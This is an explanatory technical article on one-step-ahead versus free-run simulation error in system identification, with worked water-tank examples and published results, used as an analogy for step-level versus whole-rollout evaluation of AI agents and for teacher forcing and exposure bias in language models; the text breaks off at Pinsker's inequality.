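# One-step-ahead and free-run error as a guide to evaluating AI agents on long tasks

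## One-step-ahead prediction and free-run simulation

System identification is the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of physical systems from records of their behavior. To model a heated water tank, for example, an engineer varies the heater power for a few hours, logs the power and water temperature once a minute, and fits a formula that predicts the next temperature from the last temperature and heater setting. To measure the formula's one-step error, the engineer supplies the measured temperature every minute and uses the formula to predict only the next one. To measure its free-run error, the engineer supplies only a starting temperature and the heater log, and the formula computes each later temperature from its own previous result. A model with a small one-step error can have a large free-run error.

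People who evaluate AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, can similarly score an agent on single steps or on whole runs. An agent may do well on single steps and worse on whole runs, which raises the question of how far the engineers' distinction between one-step-ahead and free-run error explains the difference.

### The tank in numbers

Let y be the water temperature in degrees above room temperature, u the heater power in kilowatts, and k the minute. Take this model:

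y[k] = 0.9 y[k−1] + 1.5 u[k−1]

In the model, the water keeps nine tenths of its warmth each minute and gains 1.5 degrees for every kilowatt. The two coefficients come from MathWorks' *Simulate and Predict Identified Model Output*, a documentation page for its System Identification Toolbox. Suppose the real tank obeys the same equation, except that a warm pipe, which the model leaves out, adds another half a degree every minute. The table shows the first five minutes, starting from room temperature. Errors are the model's value minus the measured one.

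| Minute k | Heater u[k−1] | Measured y[k] | One-step prediction | One-step error | Free-run output | Free-run error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.15 | 4.65 | −0.50 | 4.20 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 4 | 11.14 | 10.64 | −0.50 | 9.78 | −1.36 |
| 4 | 2 | 13.52 | 13.02 | −0.50 | 11.80 | −1.72 |
| 5 | 1 | 14.17 | 13.67 | −0.50 | 12.12 | −2.05 |

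Both calculations for minute 2 use a heater reading of 1 kilowatt. The one-step prediction starts from the measured 3.50 and gives 0.9 × 3.50 + 1.5 × 1 = 4.65. The free run starts from its own earlier output of 3.00 and gives 0.9 × 3.00 + 1.5 × 1 = 4.20. The free-run result omits the pipe's heat for the second minute and also carries forward nine tenths of the first minute's shortfall. The formula has no term for the pipe, but the one-step error stays at half a degree because each new measurement already includes the heat the pipe has supplied so far.

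### Definitions

A dynamic system is one whose output depends on what happened earlier as well as on what is happening now. The input is the outside influence that the engineer records or controls (here the heater power), and the output is the quantity that the model should reproduce. A lag is the number of samples by which an earlier value precedes the present one. A difference-equation model computes the present output from a fixed number of lagged outputs and inputs. With n output lags and m input lags, it has the form

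y[k] = F(y[k−1], …, y[k−n], u[k−1], …, u[k−m])

where F is a function with adjustable parameters. For the tank, n and m are both 1 and F is a weighted sum. F may equally be a neural network, as it is for Ribeiro and Aguirre (2017), in *Parallel Training Considered Harmful?*, who define the two ways of running such a model. One-step-ahead prediction puts measured outputs into F:

ŷ₁[k] = F(y[k−1], …, y[k−n], u[k−1], …, u[k−m])

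Free-run simulation puts the model's own earlier outputs there:

ŷₛ[k] = F(ŷₛ[k−1], …, ŷₛ[k−n], u[k−1], …, u[k−m])

The simulation needs n starting values and uses no measured outputs after that. Both formulas have the same function F and the same inputs u, so the simulation still uses the real heater log. The one-step error is ŷ₁[k] − y[k], and the free-run error is ŷₛ[k] − y[k]. To get a single figure, engineers usually average the squared errors over a stretch of data that they didn't use for fitting.

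Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, recommend simulation for finding out how a system would behave in new situations without running the experiment. They recommend prediction for control, because a controller has the latest measurements when it chooses its next action.

A third method, k-step-ahead prediction, lies between the two, with k now standing for a number of steps rather than the time. The model starts from measured outputs, runs on its own predictions for k steps, and then restarts from measurements. To predict two steps ahead, Schoukens and Ljung first compute the one-step prediction for the moment in between, then put it into F in place of the missing measurement, along with any older measurements F needs. Engineers commonly restart at every sample, so that every plotted point is k steps later than the newest measurement used to predict it. For the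 tank, the two-step-ahead error is then 0.95 degrees at every minute from the second onwards, and the three-step-ahead error is 1.36 degrees from the third. These are the free run's errors at minutes 2 and 3. If F is linear and is the best possible one-step predictor, the recursion also gives the best possible k-step predictor. If F is nonlinear, the recursion gives an approximation, because applying F to an average forecast does not in general give the average result.

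When the horizon k is 1, this is ordinary one-step prediction, and the MathWorks software treats an infinite k as simulation. In a MathWorks demonstration on recorded data, the model fits better at five steps than at ten, and its ten-step fit is about the same as its simulation fit. The starting measurements had probably lost most of their influence after ten steps.

### Series-parallel and parallel

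Older papers call the one-step-ahead arrangement series-parallel and the free-run arrangement parallel. In the parallel arrangement, the model runs alongside the real system and receives the same input but none of the system's output. In the series-parallel arrangement, the model receives that output too. Work on neural networks took the names from *Identification and Control of Dynamical Systems Using Neural Networks* (Narendra and Parthasarathy, 1990), which carried them over from the adaptive control of linear systems. *Investigation of MRAS Identification Techniques for the Human Operator Problem* (Colburn, 1978), a report for the US Air Force on modelling pilots, had already sorted identification methods into these two classes.

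Narendra and Parthasarathy preferred to train in series-parallel form. One of their three reasons was stability. If the plant's output is bounded, so are all the inputs to a series-parallel model, whereas a parallel model takes its own output as input and may become unstable during training. They added that two decades of work had not established the conditions under which a parallel model's parameters converge, even in the linear case. Another reason was that series-parallel training takes less computation. Training requires calculating how each weight of the network affects the error. A series-parallel model has no feedback loop, so standard back-propagation can do this one sample at a time. In a parallel model, changing a weight also changes the earlier outputs that return as inputs, so the calculation has to follow the effect through time.

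Their third reason bears most directly on testing. They argued that once the one-step error is small, the model's output nearly equals the plant's, so an engineer can replace the series-parallel model with a parallel one "without serious consequences". Their examples gave this some support. In one, they trained a network on one-step errors, let it run on its own outputs from a range of starting points, and found that it followed the same trajectories as the plant. But the plants in these examples were simulated, with no measurement noise.

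Ribeiro and Aguirre re-examined these arguments 27 years later because many papers still repeated them. They found that parallel training took only about 20% longer for the small networks usual in system identification. They accepted that signals can grow without bound during parallel training, but only with some networks and some training algorithms. A network whose hidden units have bounded outputs cannot produce unbounded signals, and the algorithm they used rejects any step that leads to an overflow.

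Noise was the larger issue. When the random disturbances inside a system are white, meaning that each is unrelated to the one before, a correct model predicts best from measured outputs. When the only noise is white noise from the sensor, a correct model predicts best in free run, because the measured outputs add nothing useful to what it already computes. Ribeiro and Aguirre tested both cases on a simulated system and compared the models' mean squared free-run errors. With white disturbances inside the system, series-parallel training had the lower error, 0.36 against 0.78. With white sensor noise, parallel training had the lower error, 0.13 against 0.58. Parallel training also did better when the disturbances inside the system varied slowly, with an error of 1.16 against 2.60. Ribeiro and Aguirre consider slow disturbances the realistic case, because they represent inputs and dynamics that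 the modeller left out. The warm pipe is an extreme example, since it pushes the temperature in the same direction every minute.

They also trained networks on a real water tank, in which a voltage sets the inflow valve and a pressure sensor measures the water level. On fresh data, the network's mean squared free-run error was 1144.6 after series-parallel training and 296.2 after parallel training. Across 100 random starting points, parallel training was usually better but occasionally produced a very bad model. They concede that series-parallel training is less likely to get stuck in a poor solution and is easier to spread over many processors. They limit their argument to systems with inputs, because without any input the free run of a stable model drifts towards a resting value, and fitting that run to a whole record makes little sense.

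There is still no single rule for which error to fit a model to. Forgione and Piga (2020), in *Model structures and fitting criteria for system identification with neural networks*, agree that fitting to one-step errors biases the model when the measurements are noisy. But they find simulation over a full record too slow for training, because each step depends on the one before. They instead simulate many short stretches of the record in parallel. MathWorks, however, advises users to fit to one-step errors because this accounts for disturbances. In its demonstration, the model fitted that way also simulates new data better than the model fitted to simulation errors. The better choice seems to depend on the noise. There is less disagreement about testing. MathWorks recommends simulation as the usual way to validate a model, however it was fitted, and Ribeiro and Aguirre compared all their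 models by free-run error.

### Tokens, agents and rollouts

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the result. When the model computes probabilities for the hundredth token of an answer, its input is the user's request and the 99 tokens it has already produced. In training, the model usually receives the correct earlier tokens instead of its own, which researchers call teacher forcing.

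An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools and receives their results. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The model generates a command to open a file. The harness, which is the software that runs the model's tools and manages its input, runs the command and adds the file's contents to that input. The model then generates an edit, then a command to run the program's tests, and so on until it reports that it has finished or reaches a limit. A rollout is a run like this one, in which the model's own outputs determine what it receives next. If the agent makes a wrong edit, later tests run on the wrongly edited file.

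To score single steps, an evaluator starts with a recorded run by a person or another agent. At each step, the evaluator gives the model the recorded history up to that point and compares the model's proposed action with the recorded one. The model's proposals don't affect later steps, because the history always comes from the recording. The share of steps judged correct is the step accuracy. To score a rollout, the evaluator gives the agent the task and a working copy of the program, lets the agent run to the end, and checks whether the fault is gone. The share of whole tasks completed is the task success rate. A hundred tasks of twenty steps each produce 2,000 step scores but only 100 task scores.

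In the proposed comparison, step accuracy on recorded histories corresponds to one-step-ahead prediction, because both use a recorded history rather than the model's own earlier outputs. The rollout corresponds to free-run simulation, because in both cases earlier outputs affect later inputs. On this view, an agent can have high step accuracy but a low task success rate for the same reason that a model of a tank can have a small one-step error but a large free-run error.

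## Why a small one-step error can hide a large simulation error

In the water-tank example, the one-step error stays at half a degree, while the free-run error passes two degrees within five minutes and would approach five degrees after an hour. A short calculation relates the two errors and shows when a small one-step error guarantees a small free-run error.

### How one-step errors accumulate

Take a linear model with one output lag, ŷ[k] = a y[k−1] + b u[k−1]. Let e₁[k] be its one-step error at step k and eₛ[k] its free-run error. In free run the model starts from its own last output, so

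eₛ[k] = a ŷₛ[k−1] + b u[k−1] − y[k]

Adding and subtracting a y[k−1] splits this into two parts:

eₛ[k] = a (ŷₛ[k−1] − y[k−1]) + (a y[k−1] + b u[k−1] − y[k])

The first bracket is the free-run error one step earlier, and the second is the present one-step error. The result is a recursion:

eₛ[k] = a eₛ[k−1] + e₁[k]

It holds exactly, whatever the real system is and whatever caused the one-step errors. If the run starts from a measured value, so that eₛ[0] = 0, repeated substitution gives

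eₛ[k] = e₁[k] + a e₁[k−1] + a² e₁[k−2] + … + aᵏ⁻¹ e₁[1]

The free-run error is therefore a weighted sum of every one-step error so far, and a determines how quickly old errors fade. If a is between 0 and 1 and the one-step error is a constant e, the sum approaches e/(1 − a). For the tank, that is −0.5/(1 − 0.9), or −5 degrees.

The closer a is to 1, the larger the gap. Suppose a system follows y[k] = 0.98y[k−1] + 1, and a modeller gets the constant right but estimates the coefficient as 0.97. The system settles at 50, because 0.98 × 50 + 1 = 50. Given a measurement of 50, the model predicts 49.5 for the next step, an error of 0.5, or 1%. The table shows what happens when the model starts from 50 and receives no more measurements.

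| Steps since the last measurement | Free-run output | Free-run error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 45.6 | −4.4 |
| 50 | 37.0 | −13.0 |
| 100 | 34.1 | −15.9 |
| Final value | 33.3 | −16.7 |

The model settles a third below the true value because the steady state is 1/(1 − a). The model's coefficient a is only about 1% below the true one, but that difference raises 1 − a by half, from 0.02 to 0.03.

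This example is extreme because every one-step error has the same sign. If the errors were independent, averaged zero and had a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.5, many would cancel. The free-run error would then have a typical size of 0.5/√(1 − 0.97²), or about 2.1, instead of 16.7. The mean squared one-step error is 0.25 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the errors' signs, even though the signs greatly affect the free-run error over a long run.

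### Bounded, linear and exponential growth

A nonlinear function F has no single coefficient by which to multiply the old error, but a similar bound holds. Suppose that a change in the lagged output never changes F's result by more than L times as much. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant of F. Splitting the free-run error as before gives

|eₛ[k]| ≤ L |eₛ[k−1]| + |e₁[k]|

If the one-step error never exceeds ε in size and the run starts from the measured value, then

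|eₛ[k]| ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

If L is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − L), so the free-run error stays below ε/(1 − L) however long the run. If L equals 1, the bound is kε, which grows linearly with k. If L is above 1, the bound is ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1), which grows exponentially with k.

| L | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 6.5ε | 10ε |
| 1 | 10ε | 100ε |
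| 1.1 | 15.9ε | about 138,000ε |

Schoukens and Ljung give an example in which simulation error grows linearly. Their model is y(t) = y(t−1) + u(t), but the real system also adds a constant C at every step. The model's one-step error is always C in size, while its simulation error after t steps is Ct.

Free-run error can grow exponentially, as it does when the system that rests at 50 is modeled as y[k] = 1.01y[k−1], with nothing added. From a measured 50, this model predicts 50.5, so its one-step error is 0.5, the same size as the 0.97 model's. In free run, however, its prediction reaches 135 after 100 steps and more than 7,000 after 500.

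These bounds describe the worst case. The error can be much smaller if one-step errors cancel, if F is less steep along the path the system actually takes, or if F is a network with bounded outputs.

With several output lags, the condition depends on all the output coefficients together. Engineers arrange them in a matrix that carries the last n outputs forward by one step. In a linear model, the effect of an old error dies out if every eigenvalue of that matrix has a magnitude below 1. Milanese and Novara (2003) prove a related result for nonlinear systems in *Model quality in nonlinear SM identification*. They split the system's function into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder. They require the linear part to be stable, so that old errors fade at least as fast as Mρᵗ after t steps, with M a constant and ρ below 1. If the slope of the remainder also stays below (1 − ρ)/M, the simulation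 error of their model has a fixed upper limit. In their example, M is 19.8 and ρ is 0.952, so the slope must stay below 0.00242. They assume a slope of 0.0024, which is only just below that limit.

### Repeating the last measurement

A predictor can have a low one-step error without modelling the system. For example, the rule ŷ[k] = y[k−1] just repeats the last measurement. If the system follows y[k] = 0.98y[k−1] + 1 and starts at 0, its output rises by 1 in the first step, by 0.98 in the second, and by less each time after that. The rule's one-step error is therefore never more than 1, and it shrinks towards zero as the system settles. In simulation, the rule receives no measurements after the starting value, so it keeps predicting 0 while the system's output rises towards 50.

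The next table compares this rule with the 0.97 model over the first 200 steps, again starting from 0. Both columns give root-mean-square errors.

| Model | One-step error | Free-run error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the last measurement | 0.36 | 40.0 |
| y[k] = 0.97y[k−1] + 1 | 0.40 | 11.3 |

The rule has a lower one-step error than a model with the right form and nearly the right coefficient, but its simulation error is more than three times as large.

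Faster sampling makes one-step scores look even better. Suppose the measurements above come once a minute, and an engineer starts logging every six seconds instead. The process is the same, but its output now changes by at most about 0.1 between readings, so the repeat rule's largest one-step error falls to a tenth of what it was. In simulation, the rule still stays at 0 and ends up 50 short. Other models' one-step scores improve in a similar way, because each prediction starts from a reading almost equal to the next one.

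*A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) points out that when the sampling interval is short, an unstable model may show no significant divergence one step ahead, although its free run goes to infinity. One safeguard is to compare the model's one-step error with that of the repeat rule, which predicts the last reading again, on the same data. If both errors are 0.1, the model predicts one step ahead no better than the repeat rule does.

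### How measurement noise biases the fit

The coefficient of 0.97 may look like a careless mistake, but fitting to one-step errors can produce it even with unlimited data. Let x be the true output, with x[k] = a x[k−1] + b u[k−1], and let the sensor report y[k] = x[k] + w[k], where w is white noise. In terms of the readings, the system becomes

y[k] = a y[k−1] + b u[k−1] + w[k] − a w[k−1]

The last term and y[k−1] both contain the noise in the previous reading. When a reading is too high by chance, the next one is not raised to match, so the least-squares fit gives the previous reading too little weight. If the input also varies like white noise, the fitted coefficient tends towards a × V/(V + W), where V is the variance of the true output and W is the variance of the noise. With a = 0.98 and W equal to 1% of V, this is 0.97.

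The biased coefficient gives the best one-step predictions from those noisy readings, and the bias is a problem only when the model has to run without the readings.

Other kinds of noise can push the coefficient the other way. In *Properties of neural networks with applications to modelling non-linear dynamical systems*, Billings, Jamaluddin and Chen (1992) simulated a small nonlinear system in which the coefficient on the lagged output was 0.4. Their network's estimate was 0.398 when trained on noise-free data, but 0.652 when they added noise in which each value was correlated with the one before. They warn that a biased network can predict its training data well and new data badly. Their remedy was to add a noise model to the network.

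Fitting to simulation errors is another remedy. Farina and Piroddi (2008), in *Some Convergence Properties of Multi-Step Prediction Error Identification Criteria*, used a linear system with a coefficient of 0.8 and added three kinds of noise, one at a time. Least-squares fitting to one-step errors gave biased estimates with all three, even though the model had the right form for the system itself. In 1,000 simulated repetitions for each kind of noise, fitting to simulation errors gave estimates that showed no bias, and their spread narrowed as the records grew from 100 to 10,000 samples.

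Ribeiro and Aguirre found a similar advantage in training neural networks on free-run errors when the system had weak internal disturbances and stronger sensor noise. They trained on 1,000 noisy samples and tested on noise-free data. The mean squared free-run error was 0.39 after training on one-step errors and 0.06 after training on free-run errors.

In Ribeiro and Aguirre's tests with white disturbances inside the system and no sensor noise, training on one-step errors did better than training on free-run errors. That advantage depended on the disturbance being almost perfectly white, with slow and fast variations equally strong. When they removed the fastest fifth of the frequency range, the two methods performed about equally, at 0.53 and 0.58 (lower is better). With the fastest two fifths removed, free-run training did better, at 0.75 against 0.94, but results varied enough between repetitions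 to make the difference uncertain. Removing the slowest two fifths instead gave free-run training a clear lead, at 0.22 against 0.57.

### Gaps on real and simulated systems

One common test case is the Silverbox, an electronic circuit that behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, known as a Duffing oscillator. *Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (Kouw, 2020) fitted three models to about 92,000 samples from the circuit and tested them on 40,000 samples in which the input grew steadily stronger. The models' mean squared one-step errors were almost identical, between 5.83 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.95 × 10⁻⁵. Their simulation errors were 16 to 17 times larger, at about 0.001, and rose as the input grew stronger.

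Simulation also separated two models that the one-step test could not. Kouw's nonlinear model and a standard nonlinear model differed by about 0.02% in mean squared one-step error, but in simulation Kouw's had 7% lower error. The free-run test didn't separate every pair, though, since a purely linear model had only 0.2% higher simulation error than the standard nonlinear model.

Schoukens and Ljung used the same circuit to find out where the gap comes from. Noise in these measurements is well below 1%, so nearly all the error comes from the models' simplified structure. They fitted two linear models of equal complexity, one with a more flexible description of the disturbances. That model had much smaller one-step errors, but its free-run errors were almost the same as the other model's. Its one-step advantage came from the disturbance description, which uses recent errors to correct the next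 prediction and cannot do this once the measurements stop. Schoukens and Ljung add that a change in the input signal can turn a good prediction model into a poor one.

In a study by Milanese and Novara, the two errors ranked models differently. They simulated a nonlinear mass, spring and damper with a random input, fitted four models to 5,000 samples with added sensor noise, and tested them on another 1,000 samples. The models were a linear model fitted to minimize simulation error, a neural network fitted to minimize one-step error, another neural network fitted to minimize simulation error, and a set-membership model, which predicts the midpoint of the range of outputs that the data and some assumed limits allow. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

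| Model | One-step error | Simulation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set-membership model | 0.005 | 0.091 |
| Network fitted to one-step errors | 0.008 | 0.299 |
| Network fitted to simulation errors | 0.009 | 0.262 |
| Linear model | 0.011 | 0.267 |

The set-membership model is best on both measures, but the order of the other three models changes between them. The network fitted to one-step errors is second-best one step ahead and worst in simulation, even though Milanese and Novara picked it from several networks for its simulation performance. The linear model is worst one step ahead but beats that network in simulation. The differences among these three models are small and come from a single simulated system, so their exact order may not mean much.

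The size of the gap is harder to dismiss, since the simulation errors are 18 to 37 times the one-step errors. The system's long memory probably explains much of the gap. Its two main output coefficients are 1.8 and −0.82. In a linear model with those coefficients, a constant one-step error would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 1.8 + 0.82) = 50.

*Efficient identification of linear, parameter-varying, and nonlinear systems with noise models* (Bemporad and Tóth, 2025) reports another wide gap between one-step and simulation scores. The data came from a detailed simulator of a gyroscope, a spinning flywheel in a set of pivoting frames, sampled 100 times a second. The fit score is 100% for a perfect match and 0% for a model that does no better than always predicting the average output. On test data, a linear model scored 97.12% one step ahead and 29.91% in simulation. Sensor noise limited even the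 true equations to 98.19%, so the linear model's one-step score was only about one point below theirs, even though the gyroscope is strongly nonlinear.

Bemporad and Tóth also tested adding a noise model where none was needed. The simulated sensor noise was white, so it couldn't be predicted. One of their more flexible models scored 96.50% in simulation without a noise model. When they added one and fitted both models jointly to one-step errors, the one-step score was 97.64%, but the simulation score fell to 83.78%. The noise model was apparently capturing part of the gyroscope's behavior. With a related model that had more information about the gyroscope's state, the fitted noise model was close to zero and the simulation score hardly changed.

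A small one-step error can also hide the fact that a network needs more training. Billings and colleagues modelled the liquid level in a real conical tank with networks that used between one and nine lags of both input and output. With three lags, the one-step and free-run errors were both small. With more than six, the one-step predictions stayed good but the free-run output got worse. The larger networks' weights had not settled after one pass through the data, and the free-run output improved after two or three passes.

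### Fitting over several steps

Despite these results, people still fit models to one-step errors, mainly because the computation is easier. If a model's output is a weighted sum of known terms, a single direct calculation gives the best weights for one-step prediction. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* explains that fitting the same model for simulation is harder, and that a search can stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

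Fitting to k-step-ahead errors is a compromise between fitting to one-step errors and fitting to simulation errors. Farina and Piroddi prove that, for stable linear systems and models, the k-step criterion approaches the simulation criterion as k grows. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to αᵏ, where α is the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the model. When α is 0.8, the bound falls to about a tenth of its starting value in ten steps. When α is 0.98, that takes about 114 steps. Slow systems therefore need the longest horizons, and they are also where one-step errors are most misleading. Averaging the errors over all horizons from 1 to k makes the convergence smoother but slower.

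Forgione and Piga measured the effect of the compromise on a simulated electrical circuit with a current-dependent inductor. They trained a neural network to reproduce the circuit's voltage and current, then scored its free runs by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average.

| Training data and method | R², voltage | R², current | Training time |
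| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise, one-step errors | 0.99 | 0.98 | 114 seconds |
| Noise, one-step errors | 0.73 | 0.03 | not given |
| Noise, 64-step simulations | 0.99 | 0.98 | 182 seconds |
| Noise, simulation of the full record | 0.99 | 0.98 | about 2 hours |

When the data was noisy, one-step training produced a model whose free-run simulation of the current was almost worthless. Training on stretches of 64 steps was enough to fix this, partly because Forgione and Piga estimate the starting values of each stretch along with the network's weights, so a noisy first reading doesn't throw off the whole stretch.

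*Grammar-based Representation and Identification of Dynamical Systems* (2018) proposes a different way to use the two errors in a method that searches over many possible model equations. The method estimates each candidate's parameters from one-step errors, which takes little computation, and then judges the candidates on both one-step and simulation error.

### Where simulation is a poor test

A simulation test can also make a good model look bad. Suppose a system follows y[k] = 1.1y[k−1] + u[k−1], which is unstable, and a controller keeps it steady by adjusting u. If a model has exactly the right coefficients but a starting value that is wrong by 0.01, and it runs on the logged inputs, its error after 100 steps is about 138. The error grows because the controller chose those inputs to correct the real system's deviations, so they don't correct the model's.

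Systems that accumulate their input have a milder form of the problem. The level in a tank with no natural outflow is the running total of what pumps have added and removed, so the effect of a small error in the flow never fades. *Compare Measured and Model Output*, a help page for system-identification software, warns that for such systems, and for unstable or very slow ones, the simulated and measured levels may drift apart even when the model is quite good, at least for control. It recommends k-step prediction instead, with a horizon longer than the system's important time constants. A time constant is roughly the time a disturbance takes to shrink to 37% of its size. *Validation*, a documentation page for the ControlSystemIdentification package, also recommends testing more than one step ahead and suggests a horizon of about the dominant time constant.

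The system with coefficient 0.98 has a time constant of about 50 steps. Over that horizon, the repeat rule is no longer accurate. Starting from 0, it still predicts 0 after 50 steps, while the system has reached 31.8.

Chaotic systems are harder still, because any small difference between two runs grows until the runs are unrelated. In a standard example, x[k] = 4x[k−1](1 − x[k−1]) for x between 0 and 1, errors double at each step on average, so even a perfect model that starts with an error of one part in a million can't predict the state after about 20 steps. Ribeiro and Aguirre accept that training on free-run errors suits such systems badly, since tiny changes in the parameters produce very different runs and the search can get stuck at many poor solutions. One-step fitting still works, according to *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification*, because a single step is too short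 for the sensitivity to matter much.

The sequence of one-step errors also contains information that their average leaves out. In the 0.97 example, every one-step error at the steady state is −0.5, so a plot would reveal the fault at once. Billings and colleagues recommend a set of tests for such patterns, because an adequate model's one-step errors should be unpredictable from past inputs and outputs. When they trained a network without one of the inputs it needed, the correlations in these tests went well outside the limits expected by chance, and the pattern suggested which input was missing. For a linear model, the recursion can be used to calculate the whole free-run error exactly from the sequence of one-step errors and the model's coefficients.

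Which error matters depends on what the model is for, so Schoukens and Ljung recommend prediction for control and simulation for trying out new situations. A thermostat that reads the temperature every minute could work well with a model that is off by half a degree at each step. If an engineer used the same model to plan a day's heating with no new readings, its predictions could be off by many degrees.

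## Teacher-forced scores and text generated from the model's own words

Of the tasks language models do, writing text with no outside input is the closest to free-run simulation. An agent receives results from its tools as it works, but a model continuing a story receives only the opening lines and then its own words. The opening lines correspond to the starting values in the water-tank example, but the tank model also received the real heater log throughout.

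### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

To test a language model one step at a time, an evaluator gives it each correct prefix of an existing text in turn and records the probability it assigns to the actual next token. This is teacher forcing, used for testing instead of training. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace the method to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser and list two advantages for training: errors can't build up along the sequence, and the computer can process every position at once instead of waiting for the model's own output.

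Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on correct earlier tokens and having it generate text from its own. *SOAR* (2026), a paper on image generation, credits Bengio and colleagues with identifying it in language models in 2015. Their remedy was scheduled sampling, which starts training on correct earlier tokens and gradually replaces more of them with the model's own. According to *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), training on the model's own output from the start works badly because early predictions are close to random and make the training signal very noisy.

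Amo Alonso and Pavone also connect teacher forcing to system identification, but they compare it to open-loop identification, in which engineers fit a model to data from a system running without feedback. Such a model can have a small prediction error and still perform very poorly when a feedback controller later uses it. That comparison concerns where the data come from. Teacher forcing feeds the model recorded values in place of its own past outputs, so series-parallel operation seems the closer match.

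For two reasons, generated text can be worse than we would expect from teacher-forced scores. A longer text has more places for an error, and a model may predict worse once its input contains errors. Only the second reason depends on exposure bias, since a longer text would have more errors even if the model predicted equally well from every prefix.

### When one error is enough

Suppose a question has a single correct answer, such as a long number, and the software always picks the most probable token. The generated answer is then right if and only if every teacher-forced step is right. If every step is right, the first generated token is correct, so the model has the same input for the second token as in the teacher-forced test. It gets that token right too, and so on to the end. If some step is wrong, the generated text matches the correct answer up to the first wrong step, where the model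 makes the same error as in the teacher-forced test.

An evaluator can therefore find the share of answers that the model would generate perfectly by counting the answers without a wrong token in the teacher-forced results. Averaging over steps hides this share. Suppose a model gets 99% of tokens right on 100 answers of 100 tokens each, which leaves 100 wrong tokens. The model would generate no answers correctly if each answer contained one wrong token, but would generate 99 correctly if one answer contained all 100 wrong tokens. If every token had the same independent chance of being wrong, the expected number of correct answers would be 37.

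Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari (2026), in *ROTE*, scored small models both ways. They generated strings of letters of controlled complexity, repeated each one until it filled 3,500 symbols, and trained models to predict the next symbol from the previous 100. Each model then generated the last 100 symbols, which Chen and colleagues had kept out of training. They write the chance of a perfect rollout of k symbols as

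P(all correct) = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₖ)

where εⱼ is the chance of an error at symbol j when all the earlier ones are correct. Nothing in the product depends on how the model behaves after an error.

They trained 640 models of eight designs. Average teacher-forced accuracy fell from 99.9% on the simplest strings to 92.2% at the second-highest level of complexity. The share of perfect rollouts ranged from 57.5% for the worst design to 92.5% for the best. In a smaller test on the most complex strings, they compared six designs with roughly equal numbers of parameters, four of which are shown in the table. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct symbol, and the edit distance is the share of symbols that would need changing. Lower is better for both.

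| Model design | Teacher-forced loss | Perfect rollouts | Mean edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.056 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| GRU | 0.047 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | 7 of 8 | 0.005 |
| RWKV | 0.039 | 5 of 8 | 0.134 |

In these four rows, a lower loss goes with fewer perfect rollouts. This pattern isn't general, since the two designs left out had the lowest losses, 0.031 and 0.036, and perfect rollouts every time. But a simple example shows how it can arise. A model that gives every correct symbol a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.051 and never picks a wrong one. Another that is certain of 99 symbols in 100 but gives the correct symbol only 2% on the hundredth has a lower loss, 0.039, and will probably get that symbol wrong.

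The edit distances also show how much the output after an error can vary. The Transformer's one failed rollout was wrong in about 4% of its symbols, while RWKV's three failures averaged about 36%. These differences may be due to chance, because each design had only eight rollouts, some of them on the same strings. Chen and colleagues warn against extending their results to natural language or large models.

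### Why a token can be exactly right

Even a much better model of the water tank would be off by a fraction of a degree, because a prediction on a continuous scale almost never equals the measured value exactly. Each step of a free run therefore adds at least a little error.

A language model's output is also inexact, since it's a list of probabilities, but the software then picks one token from the list. If the correct token has a probability of 0.9 and the software picks the most probable token, it picks the correct one, and the missing 0.1 doesn't carry over into the next input. Picking a token works like rounding, and at most steps it can remove the error completely. If the software instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will pick a wrong one a tenth of the time in this example.

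When rounding goes wrong, however, the error may be large. A tank model may be off by a hundredth of a degree, but a wrong digit can turn 1,000 into 7,000.

Continuous models do not do this rounding, and their errors can grow when they run on their own outputs. *Autoregressive deep learning for real-time simulation of soft tissue dynamics* (2026) describes a network that predicts how tissue moves during virtual brain surgery. After training with teacher forcing alone, the network became unstable in longer rollouts, with a mean squared error of 1.90. Mixing the network's own predictions into its training inputs reduced that error to 0.35 and the average maximum error from 6.68 to 3.50 millimetres. *RAE-AR* (2026) reports a similar problem in an image generator, where even a slight deviation in one generated token grows over later steps. Its remedy is to add random noise to the inputs during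 training.

### What the summed log loss guarantees

Most requests for text have many good answers, and software often samples tokens at random, so an exact match is the wrong test. Evaluators can still compare the range of texts a model generates with the range it should generate.

Let P(x) be the probability that a reference source, such as the people who wrote the training data, produces the text x = x₁…x_T after a given prompt. Let Q(x) be the probability that the model produces it. By the chain rule of probability, each of these is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over tokens. Averaging over texts from the reference source gives

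KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E_P[log P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − log Q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)]

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. On the right, every prefix comes from the reference source, as in teacher forcing. Each term is the model's average log loss at that token minus the lowest average loss any model could achieve there. These excess losses add up to exactly the divergence between the distributions of whole texts.

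Pinsker's inequality turns this into a statement about generated text:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

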